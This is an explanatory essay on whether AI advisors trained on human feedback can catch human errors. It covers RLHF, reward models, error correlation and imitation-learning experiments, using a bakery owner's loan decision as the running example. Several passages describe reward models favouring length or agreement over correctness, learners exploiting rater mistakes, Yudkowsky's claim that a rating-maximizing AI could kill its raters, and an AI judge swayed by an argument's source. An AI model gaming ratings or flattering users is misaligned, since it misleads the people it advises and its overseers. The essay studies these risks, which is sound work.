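# Whether AI advisors trained on human feedback can independently check human judgment

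## How is an AI advisor made from human judgment, and why does that raise doubt?

An AI advisor is an AI system, usually a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people ask for a judgment or for criticism of their own judgment. It learns from what people have written, and its developers then adjust it, partly using people's ratings. It may therefore share the mistakes that people ask it to catch. How far it can still correct them depends on how training works, what kinds of mistakes people make, and what counts as a second opinion.

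Suppose the owner of a small bakery has lost money for two years and is deciding whether to take out a second loan. She lists her reasons for borrowing: she has already put 90,000 dollars into ovens and a lease, which would be wasted if she closed; last December was her best month so far; and her regular customers keep telling her how much they love the place. She gives the list to an AI advisor and asks whether her reasoning is sound. A good critic would point out that the 90,000 dollars is gone whatever she decides (letting money already spent influence the decision is called the sunk-cost fallacy), that December sales are a poor guide to sales in other months, and that regular customers are a badly skewed sample. She needs an answer that doesn't come from the same habits of thought as her list.

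### Pretraining and human feedback

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on how it built six language models, attributes most of a model's knowledge and its general command of language to this stage. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5. The model is trained to match what people write, whether or not it is right. For example, text about failing businesses contains both the accountant's warning about sunk costs and many owners' explanations of why they cannot stop now, and a good predictor has to be able to produce either.

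A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions in a useful way. Developers therefore train it further on human feedback, which means that people rate its answers and the model is adjusted to score well. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual set-up. A rater holds a conversation with the model, sees two possible answers and marks which is better, often on a scale with several steps that developers later reduce to a plain choice. Developers ask for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Comparisons also suit questions without an answer key. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* puts it, "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer." The winning answer only has to look better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

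People cannot rate every answer that a model produces in training, so developers fit a reward model, a second model trained to predict human ratings. It assigns each answer a score, and a formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability. In the notation of *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), for a question $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r$,

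$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and two points about 0.88. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C), and real raters break both assumptions.

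The formula has no term for truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that the score approximates human preferences and "not the ground-truth reward, which is unobserved." If seven raters in ten prefer a warm reply that encourages the bakery owner to borrow over a blunt one that tells her to stop, a reward model fitted as intended will score the warm reply about 0.85 points higher.

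The last step is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. It trained the model to imitate answers that people wrote, fitted a reward model to comparisons between answers, and then adjusted the model towards high scores. The human contribution was small compared with the pretraining text. Manning's *Alignment through principles*, a book chapter on the methods that followed, gives a figure of about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model.

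### Feedback from other AIs and from checkable questions

AI feedback is one of two further ingredients that do not come directly from human ratings. In Constitutional AI, people write down principles, and a language model uses them to decide which of two answers is better, in place of a human rater. A newer variant uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. An AI judge marks each criterion separately, and the marks add up to a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this method depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Developers accept that dependence mostly because AI feedback is faster and cheaper. In the early years, only people could supply reliable feedback. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on the subject, AI-made training data became good enough for this stage once models of GPT-4's class arrived.

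The other ingredient is training on checkable questions, whose answers developers can confirm without relying on the judgment under test. A program compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs code against a set of tests, and the model receives a reward if the result passes. This part of training depends least on anyone's opinion, though people still decide what to reward and by how much. In one part of K2-Horizon's training, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0, and an admission of ignorance 0.25 if the question had an answer. On such a question, guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance when the guess has more than a one in four chance of being right. That threshold is a human choice about how much caution is proper. For the bakery, a program can check the loan repayments but not whether the owner should borrow.

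How much each ingredient counts in a 2026 model is only partly public. Pretraining took most of the compute for K2-Horizon. *Olmo 3* (2025), on another open model family, also reports that pretraining took the majority of processor hours, with about nine days for all the later stages. But compute is a poor guide to influence, because the later stages strongly affect whether the bakery owner gets advice more like the accountant's or more like her fellow owners'.

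Within those later stages, human ratings have become less central, at least where developers publish their methods. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from InstructGPT's single pipeline to the 2025 R1 model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which centered on large-scale training on checkable tasks, and then to the recipes of 2026, many of which train separate specialist models and combine them. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) lists training on human feedback as one of seven stages that follow the initial imitation training in Nemotron-Cascade 2, a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. DeepSeek went further and dropped the conventional reward model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Simple rules score the tasks that are easy to verify, and the model itself grades answers to the rest against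 rubrics, starting from a minimal set of human annotations. For the largest K2-Horizon model, every reward in the reinforcement learning stage came from a program or an AI judge.

The makers of the most widely used models disclose less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, mentions crowd workers who carry out "preference selection" and a long stage of training towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution. The company's training summary for Opus 5 also lists preference data and feedback from users, such as thumbs-up clicks. Neither document gives proportions. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

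Human judgment can shape much of a model's training even when direct human ratings are a small share of it. People write the principles and many of the rubrics, and the AI judges learned from human text. Even synthetic text, which makes up about 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data, comes from models trained on human text.

### Noise, systematic error and ignorance

Whether this matters for the bakery owner depends on the kind of mistakes in the human material. Noise is error that scatters at random and cancels out when many judgments are averaged. One rater comparing two replies to her is tired and clicks the wrong button, while another has an unusual taste for bullet points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree because they work under time pressure and come from different cultural backgrounds. Noise of this kind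 weakens the signal without reversing it. If 80 percent of careful raters would choose the better reply, but one click in five is random, the share choosing it falls to 74 percent. Its lead, measured in log-odds, shrinks from about 1.4 to about 1.0.

A systematic error is one that most judges make in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. Suppose most raters are swayed by the 90,000 dollars, as the owner is, and so mark down the reply that dismisses it. Increasing the number of ratings from 100 to 10,000 would let the developers estimate the size of that majority to within about one percentage point instead of several, but the reward model would then reproduce the raters' mistake more faithfully. In related work on using human ratings to evaluate AI, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out that raters can be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, and that their habits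 distort scores in predictable ways.

Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge a reply. The loan contract may contain a personal guarantee that puts the owner's house at risk, and a rater who has never heard of such guarantees cannot tell which of two replies describes it correctly. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, lists knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases among the reasons ratings go wrong. Raters who guess add noise, but those who rely on a cue, such as which reply is longer or sounds more confident, add systematic error, because others with the same knowledge gap will use the same cue. The paper reports that reward models often put more weight on length, or on agreement with the user, than on factual correctness.

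How biased feedback is depends on the standard used to measure it. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning calls human preference data "high-noise/low-bias" and AI-made preference data the reverse. If the standard is what people prefer on average, human data will have little bias almost by definition, and an error that nearly everyone makes will not count as bias. The bakery owner is worried about errors of this kind.

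### The circularity argument

The doubt about AI advisors can be put as an argument with three premises.

1. The standards by which an AI advisor judges come from human judgments.
2. What a learner takes from a source carries the source's errors.
3. A checker with the same errors as the person it checks cannot detect them.
4. Therefore an AI advisor cannot check human judgment.

The first premise rests on the history above. It covers AI feedback as well as human ratings, because the principles and the judges both come from human material. It applies least well to training on questions whose answers can be checked. The third premise depends on the idea of a shared error, in which the advisor and the person it checks are wrong in the same way. An advisor built from the judgments of people swayed by sunk costs would not flag the owner's remark about the 90,000 dollars. She would then borrow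 with more confidence, even though the advisor had in effect only repeated her own judgment.

The best-known statement of the second premise comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and deeply pessimistic writer on the dangers of advanced AI. "Human raters make systematic errors - regular, compactly describable, predictable errors," he writes in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). A learner that looks for the best explanation of a set of ratings will do better with "what raters approve of, mistakes included" than with "what is actually good," because the first predicts the ratings even where raters make mistakes. If those mistakes follow a simple rule, as "compactly describable" implies, the rule is easy to learn. On this view, a more capable learner models human errors more exactly instead of outgrowing them, and a system that then seeks high ratings will favor the cases in which people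 err.

Yudkowsky concludes that a powerful AI that perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the people giving them, which is a far larger claim than the circularity argument needs. He also doesn't believe that human ability sets a ceiling for machines. In the same essay, he cites AlphaZero, which overtook all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He argues that reality "hits back" at a wrong belief about facts, but that nothing comparable corrects a wrong standard of what is good. His position therefore allows for an advisor that forecasts the bakery's cash flow better than any human accountant but has still absorbed human mistakes about what makes advice good. People who are trying to make human oversight work share part of the concern. Hilton and Irving report in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that the UK's AI Security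 Institute and Anthropic have both named systematic human error as a weak point of debate, a procedure in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a human decides who won.

Defenders of the opposing claim accept most of the history but reject the all-or-nothing conclusion. An independent check is a second judgment whose errors are not tied to those of the first, and independence comes in degrees. An advisor that shares many of the owner's errors, but not all, can still catch some. The defenders look for this partial independence in one or more of three places.

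Inductive bias is a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit several. "Good advice" and "advice that raters like" agree on most examples, so a finite set of ratings may not settle which of the two a model learns. If a model already trained on trillions of words is biased toward the first, it will disagree with its raters in some cases where they are wrong. Yudkowsky expects models to learn the second. DeepSeek's engineers, in practice, lean toward the first when they rely on the model's own reasoning to extend a few human annotations to many complex tasks.

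The argument from breadth rests on the fact that people do not all make the same mistakes at the same time. The pretraining text contains examples of the sunk-cost fallacy, but it also contains writing by people who noticed the fallacy. It includes accounts of insolvency, commentaries on loan guarantees and memoirs of people who closed a business in time. Neither the bakery owner nor any single rater has read all of it.

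Finally, the advisor could check her judgments for consistency even if it had no better standard than hers. It could ask whether she would borrow the same sum today to buy this bakery, with these losses, from a stranger. If she says no and can't name a difference that matters between the two cases, at least one of her two answers needs to change.

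## What makes a second opinion independent?

Two good judges agree most of the time because both are usually right. If the bakery owner and her accountant each answer five out of six yes/no questions correctly, they must agree on at least two thirds of them, even if they have never met. To find out whether one judgment depends on another, we therefore have to set aside the agreement that comes from both being right. Zach Barnett does this in *Belief Dependence* (2019) by holding the truth fixed. Two judges are completely independent if, when the right answer is yes, learning that one said yes does not change the chance that the other did, and the same holds when the right answer is no. Neither judge then errs more often on the questions that the other gets wrong.

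A second opinion has independence of errors when whether it is wrong doesn't depend on whether the first is wrong. This differs from independence of origin, which means that neither judgment came from the other or from a common source. Barnett, a philosopher, illustrates the difference with an example. One person tells a chicken's sex by its head movements, and millions of others go by its strut. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Suppose the one person says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male. Even if each of the millions discovered the strut method alone, they are all wrong about the same chickens. Their opinions therefore count as one, and an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely.

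Organizations often treat a reviewer's separate origin as a sign that it will make different errors. IEEE 1012, a long-standing standard for checking software, calls for technical, managerial and financial separation between the checkers and the developers. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that two firms can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model. Ghanem treats independence as a property of a pair of judges, so a reviewer can be independent of one author but not another. By the same reasoning, an AI advisor could be a poor check on the people who rated its answers but a better check on a bakery owner whose mistakes differ from theirs.

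### How often both judges are wrong

If one judge errs on a share $p$ of questions and another on a share $q$, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

The product $pq$ is how often both judges would err if their errors were unrelated. The other term adds the effect of the correlation between their errors, $\rho$, which is zero when the errors are unrelated and positive when they tend to coincide. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the formula to pairs of AI models judging the same claims, but the formula also holds for any two judges.

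Suppose a person and an advisor answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions, and the person gets 100 wrong and the advisor 50. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 5 questions, only the person is wrong on 95, only the advisor is wrong on 45, and both are right on 855. They agree on 860 questions, and 99.4 percent of those shared answers are right. The advisor disagrees with 95 of the person's 100 wrong answers, but also with 45 of the person's right answers, so it is right in only 68 percent of their disagreements.

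Now suppose that the advisor errs only on questions the person also gets wrong. When the two agree, they are right 94.7 percent of the time. The advisor exposes only half of the person's errors, but it is right whenever they disagree. This is the largest overlap that the two error rates allow, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.69. If the advisor instead erred on the same 100 questions as the person, the two would never disagree, and they would be right 90 percent of the time, the same as the person alone.

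Two judges can err on the same questions without copying each other or sharing a teacher, because some questions are hard for everyone. Ghanem credits this point to Eckhardt and Lee, who studied it in software. Suppose one question in five is hard and neither judge errs on the rest. On the hard questions, the person errs half the time and the advisor a quarter of the time, independently of each other. Their overall error rates are then 10 and 5 percent. Multiplying those rates predicts that both will be wrong on 5 questions in 1,000, but they are both wrong on 25.

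| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | Agreement is right | Person's errors exposed | Advisor right in disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.5% | 99.4% | 95% | 68% |
| Clustered on hard questions | 2.5% | 97.2% | 75% | 75% |
| All the advisor's errors among the person's | 5% | 94.7% | 50% | 100% |
| Identical (advisor also errs on 10%) | 10% | 90% | 0% | They never disagree |

As the overlap in errors grows, agreement becomes less reassuring and disagreement becomes stronger evidence that the person is wrong. In each of the first three rows, there are 50 more questions that only the person gets wrong than questions that only the advisor gets wrong, because each shared error reduces both counts equally. When two judges disagree on a yes/no question, the more accurate one is therefore more likely to be right, however much their errors overlap. If an advisor shares many of the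 bakery owner's errors, its approval of the loan should give her little reassurance, but she should still take its objections seriously.

Accuracy can matter as much as independence. An advisor that errs on 20 percent of questions, with errors unrelated to the person's, would expose 80 of the person's 100 errors, more than the accurate advisor would with maximum overlap. But it would also raise 180 false alarms and be wrong in about two thirds of disagreements, so its disagreement would be a useful reason to recheck an answer but a poor way to decide who is right. Greater accuracy can also help without any gain in independence. When Gorbett and colleagues judged claims by reading models' internal activity instead of their written answers, the rate at which two models both accepted a false claim fell from 13 to 9 percent. The whole improvement came from greater accuracy, and the errors stayed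 just as correlated.

### The guru and the blind follower

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the best-known argument for discounting agreement. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A follower is as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing from hearing the follower.

Goldman's proof compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim $H$ were true with how likely it would be if $H$ were false. Let $X$ stand for the fact that one judge believes $H$, and $Y$ for the fact that another does. The strength of their joint support is

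$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}.$$

The right-hand fraction measures how much the second judge adds to the support for $H$. If $X$ believes $H$, a blind follower is certain to believe it too, whether or not it is true, so the fraction is 1 and the support doesn't change. The fraction is also 1 for someone who follows $X$ only 80 or 40 percent of the time, as long as the rate is the same for $X$'s true and false beliefs. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

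The earlier figures illustrate the fraction, assuming that each judge errs equally often on true and false claims and that $H$ starts out as likely as not. When the person, who errs 10 percent of the time, endorses $H$, the odds that it is true become 9 to 1. If an advisor with a 5 percent error rate and unrelated errors agrees, the odds rise 19-fold to 171 to 1, which is the 99.4 percent in the table. If all the advisor's errors fall among the person's, its agreement only doubles the odds, to 18 to 1, or 94.7 percent. Agreement from an advisor with identical errors leaves the odds unchanged.

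An AI advisor that would endorse any plan the bakery owner described would be a non-discriminating reflector of her. An advisor that occasionally objected could be one too. In one of Barnett's cases, a student called Chad rolls a die before each exam question. He copies his classmate Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes down the opposite. Chad disagrees with Beth one time in six, and he does better than chance because she does, but anyone who already knows Beth's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six. The bakery owner needs an advisor that objects more often to bad plans than to good ones.

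The bakery owner can also make the advisor less independent by the way she asks. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, gives the example of a doctor who, when asked for a second opinion, sets aside the first doctor's diagnosis and works only from the symptoms and test results. The bakery owner made that harder for her advisor by opening with her reasons for borrowing. She could have handed over the accounts and the loan contract and asked for a verdict before giving her own.

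Some philosophers think Goldman's principle is too strong. Coady's *When experts disagree* (2007) calls it false in general and gives a qualified defense of siding with the greater number. According to Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, his main reply is that people who follow a weather forecaster may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record all rely on her, their reliance is evidence that she is good. Alves and Posselt also report Jennifer Lackey's reply that a person can depend on an expert completely and still do so critically, by assessing the expert's reliability and watching for contrary evidence.

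Barnett answers that such cases fit the principle once we ask whether anyone could have predicted the agreement with certainty. If Chad first considers whether Beth is any good at logic, and might have decided against her, then his copying her is evidence about Beth. If we already know that he checked and approved of her, the copied answer adds no evidence beyond his approval. Barnett's response seems right, and it is compatible with Goldman's condition, which requires only that the second judge be somewhat more likely to agree when the first is right. The replies show that few real followers are as blind as the guru's, but they don't refute the argument against blind ones.

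In another of Barnett's variations, Chad copies each of Beth's answers and then double-checks it, with a 50 percent chance of catching a mistake. Suppose Beth errs on 10 percent of questions and Chad never changes a right answer to a wrong one. He then errs on 5 percent, all of them questions Beth also got wrong, which matches the third row of the table. So he catches half of her errors even though he starts by copying her answers.

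### Programs that failed together

Engineers had proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. The calculations behind this method, called N-version programming, assumed that independently written programs would fail independently. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program from one specification without discussing the work with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson put every version through 200 acceptance tests, then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with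 those of a program they had good reason to trust.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed. The shared failures involved programs from both universities, so they did not come from one university's teaching. For example, one Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

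Some of the faults clearly came from shared misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may have been hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing may remove one-off slips but leave common misconceptions. If so, checking a piece of work can raise the correlation among the errors that remain.

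The experiment used a single small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for all software. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions may still help, but by less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Their data support this. No input caused more than eight of the 27 programs to fail, so a majority vote among all of them would have been right in all one million tests.

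N-version programming has come back now that AI makes extra versions of a program cheap to produce, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) on the software blog Shape of Code. Ghanem mentions two repeats of the experiment with AI coding agents in 2026, and both found substantial common failure.

### Human critics also learn from the culture they criticize

The circularity argument is that a shared source leads to shared errors. The parity reply is that the same reasoning would apply to people, since every human critic learned from teachers, books, and the approval and disapproval of others. If a shared source guaranteed shared errors, nobody could correct the culture that taught them, and some people clearly have. Copernicus learned astronomy from a tradition that put the earth at the center, and he used many of that tradition's observations to argue that the sun was there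 instead. Similarly, four of the students who wrote the missile programs made the mistake about cosines, but the other 23, with broadly similar training, did not.

The reply shows that human origins don't prevent an advisor from checking human judgment, but it is much weaker evidence about how often such an advisor will do so. We remember the critics who turned out to be right and forget the larger number who repeated their culture's errors or replaced them with worse ones.

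Goldman describes two ways in which a second judge can avoid a first judge's mistake. One is to bypass the first judge entirely, as a separate eyewitness or experiment does. An advisor that works only from text has little ability to do this, because it has not observed the bakery and has the accounts only if the owner supplies them. The other is to examine the first judge's reasons and test them against objections that the first judge never considered. A language model can do this even if people wrote all the text it learned from. For example, it can raise the possibility that December is not a typical month.

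Judges must differ in some way to find such objections. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, separates thinking for oneself from having a different perspective, and argues that both help by exposing a claim to more lines of criticism. Wright notes that ten identical experts who each think for themselves are rather like one expert checking the same evidence ten times. A human critic may have a trade, a second language or a grievance that the neighbors lack. An AI advisor draws on far wider reading than any of them, but every copy of a model draws on the same reading, so a mistake that one human critic would make once can recur in millions of conversations. An AI advisor on a par with human critics could therefore be a useful check, but only measurement can show how far its errors overlap with ours.

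### Taking an advisor's word and checking its evidence

Besides giving verdicts, the advisor can supply something that a person can inspect. Suppose it tells the bakery owner that clause 14 of the loan contract makes her personally liable for the debt. She can read the clause herself, and once she has, the advisor's training and error rate no longer matter on that point.

Mathematics has the clearest cases. Someone who has tried a few dozen values may believe that $n^2+n+41$ is prime for every whole number $n$. An advisor can refute this by suggesting $n=40$, which gives 1,681, or 41 times 41. The counterexample would be just as good if all the advisor's raters had shared the mistaken belief and the advisor had picked 40 by luck.

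Goldman draws the same distinction for human experts. A listener can become justified in a conclusion by seeing that the premises are true and support it. Or the listener can notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other does not, infer that the first knows more, and accept that expert's conclusion. The justification depends on the expert's reliability only in the second case. Dellsén likewise separates taking someone's word from weighing the evidence they present, and counts only the first as a loss of autonomy. Two people who exchange evidence will often form more closely correlated opinions, but Wright points out that they may also become more accurate, because together they can rule out alternatives that neither could exclude alone.

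*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) concludes that people should ignore the source of claims they can inspect directly, but that with testimony, the speaker's identity counts as evidence. AI evaluators sometimes let the source affect their ratings even when they can inspect the argument itself. In one of Loi's experiments, GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of the same argument about national security on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average rating was 0.64 when the argument was attributed to the College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an antiwar group. For an argument about civil rights, the same two names made almost no difference. Leaving the author's name off an argument can help a person get it judged on its merits, especially if that person wrote it.

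Inspection has limits too. Many expert arguments rest on premises that an outsider cannot check, and Goldman warns that the outsider may then rely on signs such as quickness and polish, which a skilled debater can fake. An advisor can also mislead by choosing which true statements to present. And the bakery owner has to inspect the advice with the same habits of thought that produced her list. She can confirm what clause 14 says by reading it, but to accept that the 90,000 dollars should not affect her decision, she has to follow reasoning that she has so far resisted.

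An objection gives her something to examine, but if the advisor reads her plan and reports no flaw, she has to rely on its accuracy and independence. It helps a little to ask what it looked at. If it lists the clauses it read and the months of sales it compared, she can check that list against the documents, although no list will include a problem that neither of them thought of.

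## Which human errors does training pass on, and which does it filter out?

Long before language models existed, psychologists found that a crude formula fitted to a person's judgments is often more accurate than the person. This is evidence against the circularity argument's assumption that a learner adopts its source's errors.

### Formulas that beat the people they copy

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Each psychologist had rated the same 861 patients from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted the psychologist's ratings. He fitted these formulas without using the patients' real diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologists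 they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. Most formulas were still more accurate than their psychologists when Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest.

A psychologist may rate the same profile differently on a tired afternoon, whereas a formula always gives the same scores the same rating. But the formula also discards anything the psychologist notices that a weighted sum cannot express, such as a telling combination of two scores. Both effects appear in an equation for the two correlations with the diagnoses:

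$$r_{\text{person}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e.$$

Here $R_e$ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, $R_s$ how well the formula, also a weighted sum, predicts the psychologist's own ratings, and $G$ how closely the two sums agree. $C$ measures how well the psychologist's departures from the formula track what the best sum misses in the diagnoses. For the average psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08. Departing from the formula therefore lowered the psychologist's accuracy by 0.072, while the insight in those departures raised it by 0.046, leaving the psychologist 0.026 less accurate than the formula.

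Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. Fitting a formula to the averaged ratings did not improve them, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. Averaging had also removed personal quirks, which a formula fitted to one psychologist keeps. But an actuarial formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44, so the 29 psychologists together were still weighting the scores wrongly. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who warned that if judges share a misconception about which information matters, a formula fitted to their judgments will reproduce it.

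*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) shows that removing noise only partly explains why formulas fitted to judges' predictions do better than the judges. The fitted formulas did better on average in five data sets, including Goldberg's. Dawes and a colleague also tried random weights, fixing only whether a higher score should raise or lower the prediction. These did about as well overall as the fitted formulas, and equal weights did better in all five data sets. For example, when students at Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades, their predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades, compared with 0.50 for formulas fitted to their predictions, 0.51 for random weights and 0.60 for equal weights.

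Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same scores tend to rank people similarly. For two unrelated scores $X$ and $Y$, the sums $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ still have a correlation of 0.80. The fitted formulas inherited the judges' mistakes about how much each score should count, but those mistakes did limited harm. The judges contributed their knowledge of which scores to look at and whether each should count for or against a person. Counting a score in the wrong direction is much more damaging. If lenders treated the 90,000 dollars that the bakery owner has already spent as a reason to lend her more, a formula fitted to their decisions would do the same every time.

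Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of Linear Judgment*, reviewed results from 249 judgment tasks and found that replacing judges with formulas fitted to their judgments improved accuracy on average. In a bankruptcy study that Dawes describes, however, 43 loan officers classified 74 percent of firms correctly, and the formulas fitted to their judgments only 72 percent. Goldberg later reversed this result for most of the officers by rescaling the financial ratios.

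### Learning chess from weaker players

A language model imitates many writers instead of a single judge, which gives it another way to remove noise. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when a model can outperform everyone it imitates. A perfect imitator assigns each answer the probability that a randomly chosen expert would give that answer. If it then picks answers with those probabilities, it performs as well as the average expert, so it cannot beat the best one. But lowering a setting called temperature makes the model favor its most probable answers. Near zero, the model almost always gives its top answer, which amounts to a vote among the experts.

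Suppose that in some chess position, players choose the best move 40 percent of the time and each of six worse moves 10 percent of the time. A model that plays moves in these proportions finds the best move 40 percent of the time, while a model that always plays the most probable move finds it every time. Suppose instead that the other 60 percent of players all fall for the same tempting capture. The first model still finds the best move 40 percent of the time, but the second always plays the capture. Choosing the most probable answer removes scattered errors, but when most people make the same error, the model makes it every time.

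Zhang and colleagues trained small models on the written moves of chess games from the website Lichess. The models never saw a board or the rules. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. The researchers measured each model's rating in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature close to zero, the first two models reached about 1500, well above any player they had learned from. At ordinary temperature, this advantage disappeared.

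Much of the gain came from a few critical positions. In games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably for a while and then making one bad blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote among them avoids most blunders.

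The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less varied play among stronger players, who they found chose more similar moves in common positions. In their account, a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player who makes such mistakes. Voting can remove random mistakes, but it cannot supply an understanding of the game that all the voters lack. The researchers say their result shows that errors were removed and is not evidence of new reasoning.

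### When most people share a misconception

Voting fails when most people are wrong in the same way, but a model can still learn the right answer if the people who know it write about the subject more than others do. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. They call the removal of scattered errors skill denoising. They tested both by training a language model on sentences from simulated experts, who each knew some facts about the people and places in a fictional world and had false beliefs about the rest.

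In the denoising test, each expert was right about only 20 percent of the facts. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly because their false beliefs differed. In the selection test, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert good knowledge of only a few. When experts wrote mostly about the areas they knew, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. Its accuracy fell as experts wrote more outside those areas.

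With two experts, $a$ and $b$, selection requires that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0,$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are how well each expert answers a question and $g_a$ and $g_b$ are how likely each is to be the one who wrote about it. On average, the better informed expert must also be the more talkative one. Pretraining text meets this condition on some subjects. People who write about the legal effect of a loan guarantee are often lawyers. On whether to keep a struggling business going, many of the writers are owners with money at stake. Human ratings probably meet the condition less often, since raters usually judge the answers they are given and do not choose subjects they know well.

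Abreu and colleagues add a third route, skill generalization, in which a model combines facts that no single expert knew together. If one expert knows where a person was born and another knows who governs that town, the model might infer who governs the person's birthplace. This was much harder. A model with a billion parameters answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for simple guessing strategies. When the researchers let it write out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60 percent correctly. The researchers simulated all these experts and chose how their errors were distributed. The experiments therefore show what a learner can do with errors of a given kind, but not how common each kind is among people.

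### Strong students with weak teachers

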